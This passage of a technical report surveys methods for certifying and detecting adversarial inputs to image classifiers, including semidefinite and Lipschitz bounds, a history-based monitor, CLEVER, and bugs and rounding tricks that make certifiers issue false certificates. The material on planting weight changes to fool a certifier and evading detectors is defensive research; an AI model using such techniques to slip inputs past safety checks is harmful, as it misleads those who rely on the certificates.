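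Semidefinite bounds are usually tighter because they account for products of neuron values. The conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU with input v and output z, but the last one contains products, which a linear program cannot handle. The semidefinite method puts the products of all pairs of values into a matrix and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. Every true matrix of products is positive semidefinite, but so are many other matrices, and allowing those makes the bound loose.

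The semidefinite bound's extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. Maleki and Adibi tested two digit classifiers, each with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. On their six-core processor, the semidefinite bound took about 35 minutes per rival label and an average of 329 minutes per image, since each digit has nine rival labels. At ε = 0.1, it certified 88% of the images on both networks. The linear bound certified 82% on the network trained to make linear bounds tight, but only 42% on the other, which its designers had trained with a semidefinite method. On that second network, a linear check would have wrongly flagged at least 46% of all images as non-robust.

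### Wong and Kolter's detector

Wong and Kolter detect attacks by running the linear bound on each incoming input and flagging any input it does not certify. They use the predicted label because the true one is unknown. By the symmetry argument, this misses no attack of size up to ε. The guarantee holds for any ReLU network, however it was trained, as long as rounding errors do not invalidate the bound.

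They did not publish a flagging rate, but their error rates bound it. Their "robust error" counts every test input without a certificate for its true label, including all misclassified inputs, which can never have one. The detector flags inputs without a certificate for their predicted label, and some misclassified inputs may have that certificate. The share of clean inputs that it flags is therefore at least the robust error minus the ordinary error, and at most the robust error.

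| Dataset and ε | Flagged, normal training | Flagged, robust training | Ordinary error, normal → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9–100% | 4.0–5.8% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 90.6–100% | 12.8–34.5% | 9.4% → 21.7% |
| Human activity, 0.05 | 76.6–81.6% | 14.1–21.9% | 5.0% → 7.8% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | 84.0–100% | 20.3–40.7% | 16.0% → 20.4% |

(For the robust house-number network, the text of the paper gives a robust error of 42.1%, where its table has 40.7%.)

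On normally trained networks the detector is useless because it flags almost everything. Most of those flags are correct, since a PGD attack raised the error on the normal MNIST network to 81.7%. Robust training reduces both the number of non-robust inputs and the slack in the bound. On the robust MNIST network, PGD raised the error to 4.1%, and the bound guarantees that it is at most 5.8%. So at most 1.7% of test images can be correctly classified and robust but still flagged. The corresponding figure is 0.4% for human activity and 6.9% for house numbers.

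The detector is thus practical mainly on networks trained for this kind of bound, and these networks classify clean inputs less accurately. On Fashion-MNIST, robust training more than doubled the error on clean inputs.

### The certified radius as a measure of trust

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, noticed that correctly classified inputs tend to have larger certified radii than misclassified ones and adversarial examples. They proposed rejecting any input whose radius falls below a threshold. The threshold is set from the data and need not equal the size of the attacks the defender expects.

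Their smallest network has three hidden layers of 30 neurons and classifies 95.8% of MNIST digits correctly. They could compute exact radii on it with ERAN, a verification tool with an exact mode and a fast mode. The fast mode used here also encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. Testing one radius took 11 seconds on average in exact mode and about 0.24 seconds in fast mode. Bisection from 0.256 down to a tolerance of 0.001 needs eight or nine tests, so an exact radius takes about a minute and a half and an approximate one about two seconds.

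Excluding zeros, the approximate radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. The fast mode can return zero even when the exact radius is positive, so this range may omit its largest errors. The range applies only to this one network. For a larger convolutional network, which classifies 98.6% of digits correctly, several days of computation did not produce the exact radii.

The approximate radii nevertheless separated the groups well on the convolutional network. The attacks were FGSM with steps of 0.1 and 0.05, Carlini & Wagner (C&W), and HopSkipJump (HOP), which uses only the classifier's labels. The table gives the percentage rejected among 100 randomly chosen inputs of each kind.

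| Threshold | Correctly classified | Misclassified | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.05 | C&W | HOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 24 | 47 | 99 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 48 | 59 | 79 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 4 | 80 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.014 | 16 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At the threshold of 0.010, the check would also improve accuracy on clean images, but nearly four in five of the images it rejected would have been classified correctly. Out of 10,000 clean digits, about 138 are misclassified. The check would reject 110 of those along with 394 correctly classified ones, and accuracy would rise from 98.6% on all the images to 99.7% on the accepted ones.

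A fixed threshold needs only one test per input, which took 0.23 seconds on this network. Across the 34 networks in the study, the average time ranged from 0.07 to 2.7 seconds on a desktop processor without a graphics card.

The results were much worse on CIFAR-10, where the main network classifies 73.7% of the photographs correctly. These are the average radii over ten inputs of each kind, for three versions of that network with different activation functions:

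| Activation | Correctly classified | Misclassified | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.05 | C&W | HOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Tanh | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

C&W and HOP search for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the boundary and leave a tiny radius. FGSM takes a single step of fixed length, which can land well inside the wrong region. On the ReLU network, its examples are almost indistinguishable by radius from correctly classified photographs. On the other two, the larger step gives a higher average radius than that of correctly classified inputs. Liu and colleagues nonetheless write that their observation holds on all the networks they trained. They attribute the weak result against FGSM to the network's low accuracy.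 This is plausible, but they could not test it on a more accurate CIFAR-10 network because the verifiers of the time could not handle the designs that achieve high accuracy.

### What a statistical threshold gives up

If a check rejects every input whose certified radius is at most a threshold τ, its no-miss guarantee covers only attacks of size up to τ. On the digit network, τ = 0.010 corresponds to a change of about two and a half grey levels out of 255, whereas the larger FGSM attack changes pixels by 0.1, ten times the threshold. The check still rejected 97% of that attack's examples because they happened to lie near a decision boundary, but examples from other attacks are not guaranteed to lie near one.

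Raising the threshold to 0.1 would restore the guarantee, but the check would then have rejected every input, because all the approximate radii that Liu and colleagues computed on that network were at most 0.04.

They were aware that an attacker might aim for a large radius, so they also used the distribution of the radii. On 25 of the 34 networks, with 100 inputs per network, a statistical test did not reject a normal distribution for the radii of correctly classified inputs. Passing such a test is weak evidence of normality, and the exact radii on the smallest network failed it. The extended check keeps a sliding window of recently accepted inputs and accepts a new input if its radius is above a threshold or if adding it does not make the radii in the window look much less normally distributed.

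The "or" defeats the purpose, because an adversarial example with a large radius passes on the first condition alone, and the second condition can only let more inputs through. In their trial with 100 correctly classified inputs, one misclassified input and 400 adversarial examples, the threshold of 0.014 by itself rejected all the bad inputs and 13 good ones. With the second condition added and the inputs arriving group by group, the check still rejected all the bad inputs but only three good ones. When they shuffled the order, it rejected five good inputs and, if we take their sentence literally, only 28 of the adversarial examples on average.

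The assumption of normality is also doubtful. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used a complete verifier to measure boundary distances on 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks commonly used in research. On 11 of them, the distances of correctly classified images fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance is normally distributed. This distribution has many inputs fairly near the boundary and a long tail of distant ones.

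The difference affects where a defender puts the threshold. Suppose the distances are log-normal with a median of 0.02, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest 2.3% then lie below 0.0074. A defender who assumes a normal distribution and wants to reject that 2.3% would set the threshold two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.0015, and would reject nothing. The simpler version of the check avoids this problem because it in effect reads the threshold directly from the sorted radii.

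Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images, so a threshold set on one should give a similar false-alarm rate on the other. The distributions for most of their adversarially trained networks did not fit the log-normal shape, so a defender should not assume a formula for those either. An image that is far from the boundary in one network also tends to be far from it in others, but there were clear exceptions, so a small network's exact distances are not a safe substitute for a large one's.

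These measurements are far too slow for a live check. Testing one radius at a time, the verifier used an average of 2.8 hours (10,162 seconds) of processor time per image. Running eight tests in parallel cut the waiting time to about 1.2 hours but raised the processor time to 7.6 hours. For some of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, the computations timed out so often that the distributions were imprecise.

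### Combining quick and slow checks

If a fast bound and then an attack both fail to decide an input, a system can send it to an exact verifier instead of flagging it. The system then makes no errors as long as the verifier finishes. If the verifier runs out of time and the system flags the input, the only possible error is a false alarm.

Suppose the bound takes 1 ms and runs on every input, the attack takes 100 ms and runs on the 20% that the bound leaves undecided, and exact verification takes 10 s and runs on the last 2%. The average time per input is

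1 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 221 ms,

about 45 times less than exact verification of everything. But 200 of the 221 ms come from the 2% that reach the last stage, and each of those inputs takes more than ten seconds. Flagging them unverified would cut the average to 21 ms. The average also depends on who sends the inputs. Neither a bound nor an attack easily settles an input whose boundary distance is close to ε, so an attacker could send many such inputs to slow the system down. If 10% of inputs reached the last stage, that stage alone would add a full second to the average.

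ERAN's complete mode first applies a linear relaxation, then runs a constraint solver on whatever the relaxation does not certify. Fromherz and colleagues ran it on 100 images for each of six networks with an L∞ radius of 0.01, and it reached a decision on every image within the 120-second limit. The median time was at most 0.08 seconds on the four digit networks and between one and two seconds on the two Fashion-MNIST networks.

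Their own method, Fast Geometric Projections, gives all three verdicts in one procedure. The network is linear within each region where no ReLU changes state. Starting from the region that contains x, the method measures the distance from x to each surface where a ReLU switches, and adds the region behind that surface to a queue if the distance is less than ε. To save time, it treats each surface as an infinite plane. This can only underestimate the distance, so the search may visit regions outside the ball but never skips one inside it.

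If the search reaches a decision boundary within ε, it tests the nearest point on the boundary's plane. If that point has a different label, the input is non-robust. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the plane may have crossed the ball outside the region where it is the real boundary. If the queue empties before the search reaches any boundary, the input is robust.

| Network | Median time | Robust | Non-robust | Unknown | Out of time |
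|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers of 20 | 0.012 s | 87 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 40 | 6.7 s | 54 | 6 | 3 | 37 |
| Clothing, 20 layers of 100, trained for verification | 0.057 s | 86 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

These results cover 100 images per network under the L2 norm with ε = 0.25. On the smallest network, an exact tool called GeoCert had a median time of 11 seconds, roughly a thousand times that of the faster method. The median understates the faster method's average time, though, because its single time-out on that network took 120 seconds, which adds 1.2 seconds to the average, a hundred times the median. On the network with layers of 40, a cautious system would flag 46 of the 100 images, only six of them with proof. Training matters more than size here, since the method never timed out on the 20-layer network, which has over thirty times as many neurons as the smallest one.

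### Cascading Robustness Verification

Maleki and Adibi combine a linear bound with a semidefinite one in a cascade. Because both bounds are sound, an input is robust if either certifies it, so the cascade certifies at least as many inputs as the better of the two. (This report calls their "false negatives" false alarms.) They ran the PGD attack separately to get an upper bound on the number of robust inputs; the cascade itself includes no attack.

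| Method, MNIST at ε = 0.1 | Semidefinite-trained network | Linear-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the linear bound | 42% | 82% |
| Certified by the semidefinite bound | 88% | 88% |
| Certified by the cascade | 88% | 88% |
| Broken by PGD | 10% | 12% |
| Time per image, semidefinite bound alone | 329 min | 329 min |
| Time per image, cascade | 191 min | 59 min |
| Time per image, fastest version of the cascade | 111 min | 35 min |

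On the linear-trained network, every image was either certified or successfully attacked. On the semidefinite-trained network, 2% remained undecided. At a larger ε on the semidefinite-trained network, the linear bound alone certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite bound alone 22%, and the cascade 36%. Since 14% and 22% add up to 36%, the two bounds apparently certified none of the same images. This is odd because the semidefinite bound is tighter and should certify every image that the linear bound does. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge. A loose bound that always finishes can therefore be useful even when a tighter one is available.

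The time savings are less certain than they look, because the cascade times in the table assume that undecided images take as long as the average image. The times are calculated from the cost formula, using average times and counting the linear bound as taking no time. On the first network, for instance, the linear bound leaves 58% of the images undecided, so the cascade time is 0.58 × 329 = 191.

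The assumption matters more for the refined versions, which split the semidefinite stage into steps. The loosest step takes 104 minutes and certifies 42% of all images, a middle step takes 152 minutes and certifies 88%, and the full method takes 329 minutes and also certifies 88%. Under the assumption, running all three in order after the linear bound takes 134 minutes on average. But the linear bound has already removed the easiest images, and if its 42% are the same images as the loosest step's 42%, that step certifies nothing new. The average then rises to 188 minutes, almost the same as for the plain cascade.

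Running only the middle step would have been faster, taking 152 minutes compared with 231 for all three steps and 192 for the first two. Adding an earlier stage saves time only if it takes less than the share of inputs it settles multiplied by the time of the next stage. The loosest step settles 42% of inputs, so it would have to take less than 0.42 × 152 = 64 minutes, but it takes 104. The linear bound easily meets this condition because it takes a tiny fraction of the time of any semidefinite step.

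Even the fastest version takes 35 minutes per image, so this cascade is for evaluating a network before deployment. A live system could use the same design with a linear bound, an attack and a strict time limit.

### Networks too large to verify

All the networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, write that verification tools usually fail on networks with more than 1,000 neurons. The 20-layer clothing network has 2,000 neurons, so networks trained to be easy to verify can exceed this limit. But Bosman and colleagues conclude that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

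Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem with a monitor, Clemont, that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Clemont stores every input the system receives, along with its output. When a new input arrives, it searches for earlier inputs within distance ε that received a different output, and raises an alarm if it finds one. Its speed does not depend on the network's complexity. They report that each decision takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds for models with more than 350 million parameters and about 150,000 input values.

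Like a successful attack, an alarm proves that the new input is non-robust. But the monitor compares each new input only with earlier submissions, so it misses any non-robust input that has no nearby input with a different label in the store. If an attacker altered a private photograph and submitted only the altered version, the monitor would have nothing to compare it with. An attacker who searched for an adversarial example by sending many slightly different versions to the live system would probably cause an alarm, because the search produces similar inputs with different labels.

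The monitor also slows down as its history grows. A direct search compares the new input with every stored one. With a million stored inputs of 150,000 values each, every decision requires comparing 150 billion pairs of values. Clemont uses indexes and parallel processing to speed up the search, but its tree-based index can be as slow as the direct search when many stored inputs lie close to the new one.

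## One-pass certificates from a global Lipschitz bound

A linear relaxation requires a new calculation for every input. A global Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's outputs can change anywhere in the input space, so the defender can compute it once, before deployment. After the network classifies an input, the check only compares the logit margin with a fixed number. In this section, a miss is a non-robust input that the check certifies, and a false alarm is a robust input that it doesn't certify.

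### From the margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of logits for an input x. F has L2 Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x') − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x' − x‖₂

for every pair of inputs. If the input moves a distance r, the list of logits therefore moves at most L·r. The label changes only if a rival's logit catches up with the winner's, and the shortest way to get there is for the winner's to fall by some amount t while the rival's rises by t. This closes a gap of 2t and moves the list by √2·t. A movement of L·r can thus close a gap of at most √2·L·r, so the label cannot change at any distance below

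r = margin / (√2·L).

Suppose L is 2 and the logits are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.3. The margin is 1.5, and the certified radius is 1.5 / (1.414 × 2) = 0.53. A check with ε = 0.5 certifies this input, but a check with ε = 0.6 does not, because it requires a margin of 1.70. The true decision boundary may still be much further away.

For a fixed ε, the check is a threshold on the logit margin, so it cannot reject the earlier input A (margin 1, falling by 10 per unit of distance) while accepting B (margin 0.5, falling by 0.1 per unit). A global bound must cover the steepest slope anywhere, so with ε = 1 the threshold is at least 10. The check then rejects both inputs, which is correct for A but a false alarm for B.

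The check adds almost no run time, because the logits are already computed and each rival label needs only one comparison. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds on a graphics card. A later version of Wong and Kolter's linear bound took 2,516 seconds for a network of the same design.

### Why ordinary networks get no useful radius

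The usual way to bound L is to multiply the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, and a ReLU never stretches a change. The product is therefore a valid bound, but it can be far larger than L.

The tent-shaped network m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows why. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches changes by √2. Its last layer subtracts both ReLU outputs, which can stretch a change by up to another √2. The product is 2. Since m is the lead of one label over the other, the certified radius at x = 0 is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is half the true distance and the same as with interval bounds. The last layer would reach its maximum stretch only if both ReLU outputs rose together. Multiplying the norms means assuming that each layer's output changes in the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive.

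These excess factors multiply across layers. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues obtained a global bound of about ten million. With that bound, a logit margin of 10 would certify a radius of about one millionth. When they searched near the test images, they found slopes averaging 96, so most of the global bound does not reflect how the network behaves around real photographs.

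A tighter bound would not be enough, because ordinary networks really are steep. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 around the same image, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34. The ordinary network is therefore less robust at this image, even though its margin is thirty times larger. Training has to keep the slope low as well as the margin high.

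### Globally robust networks and their refusals

Leino and colleagues build the check into the network as an extra output that means "reject". If j is the predicted label and yᵢ is the logit of label i, the reject output is

max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + ε·Kᵢⱼ),

where Kᵢⱼ bounds how fast the lead of j over i can change. The network rejects the input unless yⱼ is larger than this. √2·L is always a valid choice for Kᵢⱼ. A smaller one is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between the two labels' rows of weights in the last layer. In the example with L = 2 and ε = 0.5, the reject output is 2.5 + 1.41 = 3.91, so the winner's 4.0 stands.

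Training treats "reject" as an extra label that is never correct. The ordinary classification loss then penalises the network both for wrong labels and for correct ones that it can't certify. Training can reduce the second penalty by lowering the network's Lipschitz bound. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the bound from about ten million to 15.8.

Leino and colleagues also prove that two accepted inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. An attacker who starts from an accepted input must therefore move it by more than 2ε to get a different label accepted, twice the distance that the symmetry argument guarantees. The proof works for any sound check. If the check rejects the starting input, the guarantee is still only ε.

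The published accuracies bound the number of clean inputs refused, in the same way as for Wong and Kolter's detector.

| Dataset and L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified | All clean images refused | Correct, refused, PGD found no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3–4.3% | 2.1% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2–37.2% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6–41.6% | 10.8% |

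The last column is an upper limit on false alarms among correctly classified images. For the normally trained networks, no correctly classified images were certified.

Some of the false alarms come from slack in the product of norms. On the CIFAR-10 network, an optimiser found two inputs with a slope of 11.0 between them, so the true constant lies between 11.0 and 15.8. Leino and colleagues calculate that using 11.0 would raise the certified share from 58% to 64%. The rest of the slack comes from applying one constant everywhere, even though the steepest slopes they found near individual test images averaged 3.7. Estimating a local constant for each input would address this, but takes extra computation at run time.

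Leino and colleagues argue that using a global constant need not reduce the number of points that can be certified. For any finite set of points that some network can certify with local constants, they construct another classifier that gives the same labels and certifies the same points with its global constant. Its output grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so its slope is the same everywhere. But this only shows that such a classifier exists, and they acknowledge that training may not find it.

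### Networks built to have L = 1

Most later work fixes the Lipschitz constant by design instead of penalising it. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 36/255. The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every change in its input. Since it stretches no direction more than another, the product of norms overestimates the network's constant by much less than in the tent example.

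Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's *LipNeXt* (2026) combines orthogonal matrices with shifts that move features between neighbouring positions in the image. They report the highest certified accuracies for this kind of network at most of the radii they tested. They mainly compare it with BRONet, the network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

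| Network and data | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 plus generated images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 plus generated images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

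The certified share on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 has risen from 58.4% in 2021 to 81.7%. The gain comes partly from extra training images from a generative model, which also raise BRONet to 78.3%, and partly from larger networks. The best CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt has 512 million parameters, and the ImageNet version has two billion. The best CIFAR-10 network still rejects between 11.0% and 18.3% of clean images, and the ImageNet network rejects at least 15.8% at the smaller radius.

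These radii are also small when measured against L∞ attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 36/255 covers a change to every colour value of at most 0.65 of a step out of 255, so it guarantees nothing against an attack that changes every value by one step. In the BRONet paper's tests, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 21.0% under L∞ attacks of eight steps. A network trained for L∞ certificates had a certified accuracy of 35.3% at that size, but classified only 52.0% of clean images correctly.

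The approach is also hard to apply to transformers, the design behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input together, so the slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### False certificates from faulty code

The theorem rules out misses only if the program computes a true upper bound on the slope and compares it with the margin correctly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the program that Leino and colleagues released and found that it sometimes failed to do either.

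One bug was in how the program computed the reject output. It should have excluded only the winning label, by setting that label's entry to minus infinity, but it did this to every entry equal to the maximum. If all the logits were equal, all the entries became minus infinity, the reject output could never win, and the program certified the input at every ε. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so it is as non-robust as an input can be. A tie between only the top two labels removed the closest rival from the comparison, so the program could certify that input too.

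An attacker who knows the weights can look for these inputs by using gradient descent to push all the network's outputs towards zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for their MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

The other bug is in the Lipschitz bound. The program computes each layer's norm with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer's matrix M and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction that M stretches most. After each round, the program rescales the vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which is added to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer has very small weights, the vector's length before rescaling can be far below 10⁻⁹. The division then leaves the vector much shorter than 1, and the computed norm is too small.

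To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the last. The changes cancel, so the network behaves as before. But the program reported that 98.42% of test images were correct and certified at ε = 1.58, compared with 62.8% for the properly trained network of Leino and colleagues. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Somebody could publish such a network online, and users who ran the program on it would believe it was robust.

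They also describe a related rounding failure. When the weights are around 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can handle, the program computes a Lipschitz constant of zero and certifies every input.

### A verified certifier

Fixing the bugs would still leave a problem with the power method, which approaches the norm from below. Stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches it from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm. Each round replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of the old one, and takes the corresponding root at the end. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the true norm is 2, and the two methods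 give:

| Rounds | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

A certifier that used the first value from the power method would overstate the radius by 26%. None of the values from Gram iteration would make it overstate the radius, so stopping early causes only false alarms.

The new certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The proof covers the calculation of the bounds and the comparison for each input. It shows that if the program certifies an output, every input that produces it keeps its label under all L2 changes up to ε. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. The program calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Where it shortens a number to keep the calculation manageable, it adds an allowance for the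 error.

| Dataset and ε | Time to compute the bounds | Clean images refused | Extra refusals compared with the old program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 17 minutes | 4.26% | 0.02 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 20 minutes | 16.35% | 0.05 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 19 hours | 53.88% | 0.30 points |

The long calculation runs once per network, and certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds. On the MNIST network, attacks succeeded on 2.54% of the images, so at most 1.72% of all images were false alarms. The old program gave nearly the same results on these honestly trained networks, which suggests that its flaws matter mainly when someone exploits them.

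The certifier handles only networks of fully connected layers with ReLUs and no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input). This restriction partly explains why the network classifies only 57.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proof also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, but real networks use floating point, which rounds the result of every operation.

### Rounding in the network itself

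*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) had already shown that rounding can invalidate certificates, with attacks that succeeded up to 15% of the time on a neural network. Rounding was less clearly a problem for a global Lipschitz check, whose bounds are so conservative that they might hold despite the errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether it was, using the verified certifier and the three networks from the earlier study.

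He found false certificates on all three, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, he searched around every certified test image for another ordinary 8-bit image with a different label and found none. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny compared with the margins.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certified bounds stay the same because constants do not affect slopes. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, representable numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the output layer accumulates large rounding errors that the subtraction does not remove. The altered network still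 classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000. At least 24 of these certificates were false, because Murray found a differently classified image within the standard radius. With similar changes to the other networks, he showed that at least 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 were false, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's own certifier uses the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. An input passes only if its margin is large enough to cover both the change allowed by the Lipschitz constant and the rounding error. The check still takes milliseconds, rejects all the certificates he had refuted, and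 loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. Murray proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program, so bugs like those in the program by Leino and colleagues remain possible.

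## Local Lipschitz estimates: CLEVER and the 2026 margin detectors

A global Lipschitz bound must cover the steepest slope anywhere, so it is useless for ordinary networks. Leino and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average slope of only 96 near test images. Using that value instead of the global bound increases the radius for a margin of 10 from about one millionth to about 0.07. An estimate of the slope near the input can therefore give useful radii for networks not trained for verification.

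A local Lipschitz estimate lacks the guarantee of a certificate, because sampling or searching can find steep slopes but can't rule out steeper ones. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large and the check can pass non-robust inputs.

### CLEVER: the steepest slope from a sample

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known estimate, a score called CLEVER. For each rival label j, let gⱼ(x) be the predicted label's lead over j, and let Lⱼ be the steepest slope of gⱼ within a ball of fixed radius R around the input. The label then cannot change at any distance below

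min over j of gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ,

as long as this is no larger than R. There is no factor of √2 because Lⱼ bounds the slope of the lead itself. Up to this point the argument is a proof. The estimate comes in because nobody can compute Lⱼ exactly for a large network.

CLEVER draws random points from the ball in batches of 1,024 and computes the length of the gradient of gⱼ at each point. It keeps only the largest length from each batch. By a theorem about extreme values, the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits this distribution to the batch maxima and uses its upper end as Lⱼ. For example, if the largest gradient length in the sample were 3.35, the fitted upper end might be 3.5. A lead of 1.4 would then give a radius of 0.40, slightly smaller than the 0.42 from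 the sample alone.

Weng and colleagues used 500 batches and R = 5. On every network they tested, the reverse Weibull fit passed a statistical test for at least 93% of the estimates. But a good fit to the sampled maxima does not confirm the upper end, because the samples can all miss a steep region. Their appendix shows how this can happen in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where the gradient is constant on each linear region and the chance of sampling a region is proportional to its volume. If the steepest region fills a billionth of the ball, there is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 samples will miss it.

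Under the L2 norm, the estimate also relies almost entirely on samples far from the input. In 3,072 dimensions, 99.8% of the volume of a ball of radius 5 is more than 4.99 from the centre, so nearly all the samples are that far away. The Carlini & Wagner (C&W) attack found adversarial examples much closer, at an average distance of about 0.2, on the study's convolutional CIFAR-10 network.

An attack's distance is an upper bound on the true minimum distance, so any score above it is too high. Weng and colleagues compared the two on three ImageNet networks, using L2 scores for one chosen rival label at a time. The score exceeded the C&W distance for at most 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3. They note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. But on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the runner-up label was 0.599,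 more than twice the attack's average distance of 0.262. A check with ε = 0.4 based on these scores would probably pass many inputs that the attack proves non-robust.

CLEVER is also too slow for a live check. One batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Weng and colleagues found that 50 batches are usually enough, which takes more than four minutes, and the algorithm repeats the sampling for every rival label. They intended the score for comparing networks before deployment.

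### When the gradients are misleading

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER fails in the same way as the attacks it was meant to replace. In his example, a staircase function in front of an ordinary network rounds each input value up to the next of 255 levels. Apart from the lost precision, the network is as easy to fool as before. The staircase is flat everywhere except at the jumps, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points, and CLEVER's score wrongly indicates that the network is extremely robust.

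CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the theory applies. But for a function of one variable, if the ramps take up one hundred-millionth of the input range, there is a 99.5% chance that 512,000 samples will all miss them.

The same thing can happen by accident when sigmoid units saturate so far that the computer rounds their gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning of this, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. As Goodfellow points out, CLEVER's score only estimates a bound and is not itself a bound.

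Making gradients useless in this way is called gradient masking, and it was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences at one major conference that year relied on it. The paper also introduced a way around it called BPDA. BPDA applies a transformation such as rounding as usual, but computes gradients as if the transformation had left its input unchanged. This works when the transformation's output is close to its input.

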